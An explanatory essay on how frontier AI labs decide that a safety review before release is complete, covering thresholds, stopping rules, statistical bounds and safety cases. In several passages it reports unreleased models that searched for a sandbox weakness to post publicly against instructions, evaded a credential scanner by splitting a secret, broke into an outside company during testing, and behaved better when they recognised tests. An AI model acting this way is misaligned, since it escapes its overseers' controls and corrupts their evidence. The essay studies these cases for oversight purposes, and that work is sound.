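# Who Decides That a Safety Review Is Finished Inside a Frontier AI Lab

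## How a safety review before release works

In a safety review, an AI company tests a new model, writes up its risks and decides whether to release it. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier AI labs, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the largest. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The skills that help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and a model sometimes takes harmful steps that no user asked for. The labs run most of the review themselves, under rules they wrote.

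Users can put a model to endlessly many uses, so testers never run out of things to try. A stopping rule therefore ends testing, and it may be a date, a budget, a test score or a statistical bound on the chance of failure. The full review ends with a sign-off, the recorded approval of a person or body with authority to give it.

### From training to monitoring

Testing can begin while the model is still learning. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company picks one of these for early review if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By September 2026 the company was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that staff should also have to produce structured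 safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Before a model is released, staff run capability evaluations, which measure what it can do without safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Staff compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each area of risk, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Critical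 thresholds mark dangers of a new kind. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, records the company's first Critical designation. Staff had concluded that the Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

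Most of these evaluations are automated, and staff decide in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on ability, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a finished model's abilities. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, a low score on some tests can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. When staff could not rule out a threshold, the company has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it.

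OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of staff who review risk reports and recommend whether to deploy. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, work by outside evaluators and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI divides the work between automated tests and slower expert work because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and only automated tests can keep up. The expert work checks that the automated tests measure the right things.

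If the model has crossed a threshold, or looks likely to, the lab turns to safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk. These include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access and protecting the model from theft. OpenAI has its staff list the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, assign safeguards to each, and choose how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result counts as a pass. They consider malicious users separately from a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful actions on its own. For malicious users, staff need evidence that users cannot trick the model into helping them. For a misaligned model, the company may argue that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, or that people and software monitoring it would stop it in time.

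Staff then write up the case. OpenAI's Safeguards Report lists the routes to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, the known gaps in the information and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Other companies use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires approval of such a case before the general release of models that reach its thresholds for misuse. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes its main written assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, and the company adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

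The SAG may then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI also instructs the group to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, so the group has to consider delay before any executive has seen the file. The last step inside the company is the go/no-go decision on whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes this decision, while at Anthropic the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make it together. The two also approve Anthropic's risk reports and the decisions based on them.

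In a "go/no-go" decision, companies often choose something between full release and no release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company released under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A reviewer who doubts the safeguards can therefore argue for releasing the model to fewer users instead of withholding it.

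When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. Google DeepMind keeps revising the safety case after deployment. OpenAI records its reasons for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which could include further training that changes the model's abilities or a serious incident. The sign-off is therefore provisional, because new facts can reopen the review.

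### Why use inside the company may need its own decision

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before any public release. It carries risks even though the users are employees and the company can switch the model off, because the model may be working near the systems that hold the firm's source code and passwords and train the model's successors. Anthropic specifically warns about the risk to training, because a model in wide use at an AI company could interfere with how later models are trained and with the evidence staff use to judge their safety.

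OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in an unreleased model that was built to work alone for very long periods and that some staff could use. In one case, the model had found a better way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. Its instructions were to post the result only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the outside network. It found one and posted the result publicly. Staff soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces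 and reassembled them while its program was running.

The existing tests had missed this behaviour because earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier, and nobody had built tests for one that kept trying. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole run of work instead of judging one action at a time. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones still missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, still before any public release.

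Company rules now partly reflect this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI had already required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity ability. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, and always if it carries out large-scale research with full autonomy. But Anthropic can publish its analysis up to 30 days after finding that a model qualifies, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before outsiders read about it.

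A separate decision on internal use would still leave a gap, because some of the danger arises during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

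### Three questions inside the word "finished"

When someone at a lab calls a review finished, they may mean that the testers have enough evidence to describe the risk, that the remaining risk is acceptable, or that the company should release the model. People can easily confuse these claims, especially close to a launch date, but each requires different knowledge. Testers are well placed to judge the first. The second is a judgement about how much danger to impose on other people, which test results alone can't settle. The third also depends on benefits, competitors, revenue and timing.

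An invented case shows how a lab can finish testing and accept the risk of a release, yet still delay it. A lab plans to launch a model on Friday. The head of testing reports that her team has run every planned biology test and that outside experts have spent three weeks attacking the safeguards. They obtained dangerous instructions in 4 of 2,000 attempts, and the final week of attacks hardly changed that rate. She has enough evidence, since further testing would only make the estimate more precise. The risk committee accepts her estimate. It judges the risk too high for a public release, where millions of users could try repeatedly, but tolerable for a release to fifty hospitals whose use the lab can watch closely. The chief executive could now approve the hospital release but decides to wait a month, because the monitoring team is short of staff and a better filter is nearly ready. Nobody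 disputes the evidence, but another chief executive, worried about a competitor, might have launched on Friday.

The written rules at least partly separate the question of how risky a model is from the question of whether to release it. Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover the evidence on a model's abilities and behaviour, the risk that remains after safeguards, and, as a separate item, whether the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI has a distinct step for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and it may release a model that passes but doesn't have to. At Anthropic, however, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to approve the deployment plans that follow from it.

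In practice, the answer to the first question is seldom a clear yes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that the model was below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It still released the model. That may well have been reasonable, but the evidence alone did not settle the matter, and someone had to decide that a "low" risk was acceptable.

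### Where the published rules come from

The main public source on these decisions is the safety framework, a company's published statement of which dangers it tests for, what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold, and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed in that first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In December, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its own framework, which set up the SAG. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish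 such documents, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve covered safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, so parts of them now carry more weight than a voluntary promise.

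Companies' rules also change quickly, so any account of them needs a date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had issued four further versions by July. The rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too. Constantin reports that it did so because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

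A framework describes how a company is supposed to make a decision, and a system card gives the company's own account of how it made one. The companies almost never publish the minutes, votes or dissents, so an outsider can learn that a company judged a risk to be low without learning whether anyone involved disagreed. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It publishes the scope of the tests, the results and the reasons for the decision, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and sends its staff's comments on them to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. It does not commit to publishing those comments.

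## When testing and red-teaming stop

A testing team may have three weeks, a list of dangers to check and a score the model must stay under, and time may run out first. Readers of the results need to know why testing stopped, because "we found nothing serious" can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the stopping rule.

### Dates, budgets and lists

A fixed end date lets a company book outside experts and plan a launch, and it prevents a cautious reviewer from asking for more tests indefinitely. However, the date gives no information about the model. Testers who report on the last day that they found no serious flaw may have searched thoroughly, or may have spent most of the time getting their software to run.

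A deadline can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says the extra days improved elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out everything a model can do. That October, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

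The drawback of the longer interval is that models can gain more ability between rounds of testing. The old policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and its view that abilities were still growing fairly smoothly.

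A budget of hours or attempts at least measures effort. If forty experts each spend fifty hours attacking a model's safeguards and fail, the lab has some reason to think that a lone amateur would fail too. But that is only 2,000 hours in total, while a million users who each spend one minute trying to trick the released model would spend more than 16,000, and they can share whatever works.

What testers find within their budget also depends on their tools. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The model achieved at best a 190-fold speedup with the standard supporting software and reached 427-fold with experimental software. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and about forty to reach 300-fold, so the experimental software raised the model's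 result from just under a working day of expert work to more than a working week. A team that had spent its whole budget on the standard setup would have reported that the model was much less capable.

Lists of risks help staff avoid forgetting something obvious. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages in making a biological threat, from the first idea to the threat's release, so a model can't look harmless just because testers concentrated on one stage. But staff can list only the dangers they have thought of. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to post a contest entry failed in a way that no existing test covered. In a milder case, GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which few people would have thought to list.

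### When new findings become rare

Many testers stop when they keep finding the same flaws. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking work, quantifies this intuition by estimating the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. That chance is about N₁/n, where n is the number of failures found so far and N₁ is the number of types found exactly once. If many types have turned up only once, the testers have probably missed many others that are just as rare.

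Suppose red-teamers make 2,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and succeed 40 times. Thirty successes use three familiar tricks, and the other ten each use a trick that appeared only once. The chance that the next success uses a new trick is then about 10/40, or 25%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new trick is about 10/2,000, or 0.5%. If users later made a million similar attempts, about 5,000 would succeed through tricks the testers had never seen. If the team instead continues to 4,000 attempts and 80 successes, and only two tricks have appeared just once, the estimated chance that the next success uses a new trick drops to 2/80, or 2.5%, and the case for stopping is much stronger.

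This estimate is more informative than a date or a budget because it depends on what the testers found, but it also depends on how they sort their findings. If an analyst files ten one-off tricks together under "role-play", they become one type seen ten times, and the estimate falls to zero without anyone having learned anything about the model. The estimate also leaves out severity, so the unseen 2.5% might include the worst failure. Testers stop finding new failures when they run out of ideas, even if the model still has many flaws. A lab can check for this by bringing in a new team with different skills and seeing whether the rate of new findings jumps.

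### Preset scores and repeated tests

OpenAI gives each of its automated tests ("Scalable Evaluations" in its 2025 framework) a preset score called an "indicative threshold". If a model stays below these scores, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The slower deep dives have no passing score and end when the group thinks it knows enough to make a recommendation.

Choosing the threshold score beforehand makes it harder for staff to change it once they have seen the result and a launch is close. However, the automated tests may determine whether the more intensive ones happen at all, so an automated test that misses a real ability can end the inquiry. OpenAI's own principle is that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on ability, so a model that scores below the threshold may have a true ability above it. Staff need some further reason to think that the gap between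 the measured and true ability is small. The framework lets the SAG weigh all the available evidence, including how sound each test was, which allows the group to overrule a faulty test but also to explain away an inconvenient result.

People may also retest a model that misses a preset score until it passes. Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test 20% of the time by luck. The probability that it fails five independent runs in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so someone who keeps testing until it passes, up to five times, will approve it about 67% of the time. With ten tries, the figure is 89%. This can happen even if people conduct every run honestly and the final report accurately records a pass.

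The remedy is to choose the number of runs in advance and report them all. If the lab requires a pass on every one of five runs, the unsafe model gets through about once in 3,000 times. But a good model that passes each run 95% of the time would also fail this requirement 23% of the time. Labs usually retest because staff have changed the model since it failed. They still need new questions, because the change may have taught the model to pass that particular test without making it safer elsewhere. These precautions matter most when a model must pass before it can be used. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for example, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

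Repeating a test of dangerous abilities makes a dangerous model harder to miss, provided the lab counts the highest score. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints, including some with their safety training removed, and counted the highest score that any of them reached. It ran each of its AI research tests 30 times and reported the maximum in most of them. Repetition becomes a problem when a lab can choose the result that makes its model look safest.

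### What a run of clean trials proves

A statistical bound states how often a model might still fail after a given number of successful trials. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. As a check, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so a model that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

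A model that completes 300 trials without a failure may never fail, but the trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day at a million daily requests. Halving that upper bound takes twice as many trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million, all without a failure. Even one in a million may be far too high for a failure that could kill thousands of people.

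Each failure that testers see raises the bound, and the first raises it to about 4.7/n. In the invented case of the lab whose outside experts obtained dangerous instructions in 4 of 2,000 attempts, the observed rate is 0.2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.46%. The bound is also valid only if the team counts every trial. A model that fails 1% of the time will produce 300 clean trials in a row after about 1,900 trials on average, so staff who dismiss each failure as a fluke and restart the count could write down a bound of 1% that the full record doesn't support.

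The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials consist of 30 questions, each phrased ten ways, and the model always responds to the ten versions alike, the team has only 30 pieces of evidence and the bound is about 10%. Real test sets usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and outsiders can't tell where if a report gives only the number of prompts.

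### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

The 3/n bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker looks for different ones. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 reliably defeats a model's safeguards. A tester who draws 300 prompts at random has about a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who finds such a prompt by searching can post it online and reuse it, and the safeguards will fail every time.

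Attackers can keep trying until they succeed. If each attempt works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This is why labs use red-teamers who change their approach after each refusal. Their results are harder to turn into a statistical bound, because the attempts are neither independent nor random, but the attempts more closely resemble what a determined attacker would do. A lab can report how many hours its best red-teamers needed to succeed, which is often more useful than a percentage.

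A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which makes the results look better than its ordinary conduct. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that handwritten test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. If a model recognised the test and behaved better in a random 40% of trials, only 180 of 300 clean trials would count as evidence, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.7%. This calculation generously assumes that recognition is random. A model might recognise exactly those tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, since such chances are rare in normal work. The clean trials would then show almost nothing about how the model acts when it has a real chance to do serious harm.

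Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it is aware of being tested. One AI system uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to investigate each transcript from an automated audit of behaviour, and another scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reviewer would need that estimate to correct the other results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the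 company believes.

OpenAI's framework addresses the related problem of sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real conditions. Staff must either find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability. The second option at least removes any benefit from underperforming, but staff still have to choose how high the estimate should be.

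### Forecasting rare failures before release

Testers can't run millions of trials for every danger, so researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from smaller samples. One method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Testers with full access can use these probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer, even if it is one in a million and would never appear in a sample. They can then record how the highest probability grows as they test 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, and extend the curve to the number of prompts they expect after release. The forecast holds only if the curve keeps its shape and real users send prompts similar to the testers'.

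OpenAI has tried to solve the problem of realistic prompts with Deployment Simulation, in which staff run a new model through simulated everyday use before release. They look for unwanted behaviour that nobody had thought to test for and predict how often each type will occur. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog's summary of the research, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 failures in 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors reached a factor of about ten, which would put the forecast as low as 1 or as high as 100.

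An error of 1.5 is small enough to help staff decide whether a common annoyance is getting worse. The method clearly beat two simpler methods for behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half between models. Across all behaviours the results were mixed, and it was hard to improve on the assumption that the new model would fail as often as the old one. The extra work is therefore useful mainly when rates have changed, which is also when a reviewer most needs a warning.

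OpenAI says its experiments with this method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, a team would need 600,000 trials without a failure to set an upper bound at that rate. In a service that handled a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. OpenAI recommends the method for ordinary risks and still relies on traditional tests for the rare and severe ones, where testers create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to come up.

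### When the tests no longer separate models

Tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability are useful only while models fail them. A model that can't do an expert's short tasks surely can't do the expert's whole job, but a model that passes may still fail at the job. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was passing most of its tests for AI research.

Under Anthropic's definition, a model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. In one test, Opus 4.6 made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, when a fourfold speedup would have matched four to eight hours of expert work. It fell short on other tests. When building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, it passed 66% of the harder checks, below the mark of 90%. It also solved an average of 21.2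 out of 45 difficult software repairs, where the mark was 22.5. Anthropic still concluded that its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and that it would probably stop using most of them.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It asked sixteen technical employees whether the model, with better supporting software, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It did not decide in advance how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold.

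At first, eleven of the sixteen said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with such improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five, some of whose answers seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it gave the final count as none out of sixteen. Staff also estimated that the model had raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done.

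Staff who use a model every day are obvious people to ask whether it could do their colleagues' work, because they notice weaknesses that a short test misses. Several said that Opus 4.6 had enough raw capability for the job but lost track of large codebases and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. But their employer wants to release the model, and few people are good at predicting what better software will let a model do in three months.

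The detailed criticism came from METR, an evaluation organisation with access to the questions and some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected most seriously to the answer options. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought there was a 49% chance would have produced a unanimous result in Anthropic's favour. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

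METR also thought that the wording could push staff towards low answers. Anthropic opened the survey by saying that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and labelled the key table as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. It then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it didn't test the reassuring answers in the same way. METR had no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on the people questioned, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen below 50% and one unclear.

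The sample was also small. Even if sixteen randomly chosen employees all said no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still say yes, according to the exact version of the calculation behind the 3/n rule. METR questioned whether full replacement was the right thing to measure. If models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, AI progress could still speed up enough to cause the harm Anthropic was worried about.

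METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its own evaluations supported this, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. But Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

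Anthropic acknowledged that the case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and said in its policy log that month that it now needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Its policy required an "affirmative case", a written argument about the risks of misalignment, once a model had crossed the threshold. The company prepared one for Opus 4.6 anyway, as a report on sabotage risk, so that less would depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold. It could then rely partly on a safety case and less on test scores.

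Anthropic's judgements about biology grew less certain over the same year. Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower thresholds on all six short computational biology tasks. In a trial with experts, however, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made errors that would have ruined the work. In February, Anthropic judged it below the higher chemical and biological threshold then in force. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company had revised the definition of that threshold in May to match the danger better, so the February and June judgements are not quite comparable.

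The threshold for novel weapons is hard to test because it concerns whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Short automated questions provide little evidence of that, and trials with real experts are slow and expensive. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to work with others on new tests for this threshold and to run more evaluations with people. As far as the group knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for it in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

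In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, too, had not crossed the threshold. A lab that reasons from the trend across its earlier models could still miss a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic concedes in its August Risk Report that the abilities and tendencies relevant to misalignment might also change suddenly as models grow. If they did, the first clear evidence might come from the finished model, possibly after staff had begun to use it.

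## When a written safety argument counts as good enough

Whoever approves a release needs a convincing explanation of why the test results mean that the model is safe for a particular use. A safety case sets out that explanation so that others can check it.

A safety case makes a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for hospitals to use". An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and explains why the main claim follows from them. Evidence, such as test results, supports each smaller claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case doesn't have to prove that nothing can go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. A good case for releasing a model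 to hospitals therefore doesn't justify releasing it to the public.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The evidence may be weak, it may not support the claim that rests on it, or the claim may be false for a reason nobody considered. A reviewer can mark a defeater as answered if new evidence or a change to the system removes the doubt. If the doubt remains but someone with authority judges the risk tolerable, the reviewer marks it as accepted. Otherwise, the defeater is open.

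### A small case, worked through

The hypothetical lab that considered releasing its model to fifty hospitals might claim that the release would not make it significantly easier for anyone to produce a biological weapon. It could argue that an attacker would have to get a hospital account, trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, and evade the lab's monitoring. Its evidence would be the hospitals' identity checks, the red-teamers' 4 successes in 2,000 attempts, and a drill in which the monitor flagged 95 of 100 dangerous conversations.

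A reviewer points out that an attacker could steal a password. The lab gives every user a physical security key, then hires testers to try to get in with real passwords but no key. The testers fail, and the reviewer marks this defeater as answered.

She then notices that each conversation in the drill came from a single account. A real attacker could spread a dangerous request over several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. The lab has no evidence about this, so the defeater is open. Staff repeat the drill with requests split across accounts, and the monitor flags only 80 of 100. The doubt remains, but the lab now has a rough measure of it.

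If 0.2% of attempts succeed against the model and the monitor misses 20% of those successes, the chance that an attempt gets past both is 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. This assumes that the two fail independently. A trick that works on the model might also work on the monitor, and if it always did, the chance would be 1 in 500. The lab could replay the four successful attacks to see whether the monitor catches them, but the sample is so small that even if the monitor caught all four, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 53% (the p that solves (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05).

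More testing could narrow the range, but the risk committee still has to decide whether 1 in 2,500 is tolerable. It might accept the doubt because few people who hold a hospital key are likely to attempt an attack, and record that a report of missing keys would reopen the question. If staff then told the chief executive that they had "closed" every defeater, they would be hiding the fact that the committee had accepted this danger rather than removed it.

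### What the published standards ask for

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but "sufficiently minimize" sets no maximum probability for it.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its safeguards for Astra met this standard. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Staff also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where a model could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also relied on software that screens conversations, on monitoring that can stop a model's unauthorised actions, and on limiting who could use the most advanced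 hacking abilities.

Despite these large improvements, Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve jailbreak requests, and the standard gives no way to judge whether that is few enough given the other protections. OpenAI also announced its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient before it had finished collecting evidence from a new wave of red-teaming.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers DeepMind's models, requires safeguards to bring the residual risk to an "acceptable level". When a model could help people do harm, the factors staff weigh include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company plans to release the model, and how often similar harms have happened and how bad they were. Staff may also consider what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little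 risk. Under this marginal-risk argument, a rival's release of such a model can make Google's standard easier to meet.

Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". If testing shows that a model has reached none of Google's thresholds, the company considers the risk acceptable without further argument.

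Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and specifies what it must show for each kind of danger. For the less advanced chemical and biological weapons, a developer should show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, it should show that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. At first the argument may be simple and rest mostly on what the model can't do. As models improve, a developer would need evidence about how they tend to behave and about the controls on them. Once AI systems can automate research, they may also do much of the risk analysis, so Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

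This is the most detailed of the three standards, but it does not define "significantly". Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a number from any law. The standard is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic commits to making a strong argument, and to delaying its work to produce one, only if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The commitment would not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

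### Flexible and fixed standards

Anthropic defends its flexible wording by arguing that nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this. The model passed most of the old research tests, so a fixed rule based on them could have stopped a harmless model or forced staff to keep running tests that were no longer informative.

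A fixed score can also measure the wrong thing. If OpenAI had required a model to refuse 90% of jailbreak requests, Astra would have passed, but the rule would not have covered the screening and monitoring that back up the model's refusals.

Flexible standards are a problem because the company that writes them also decides whether it has met them. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until that happens, the company's own leaders decide whether an argument is strong enough.

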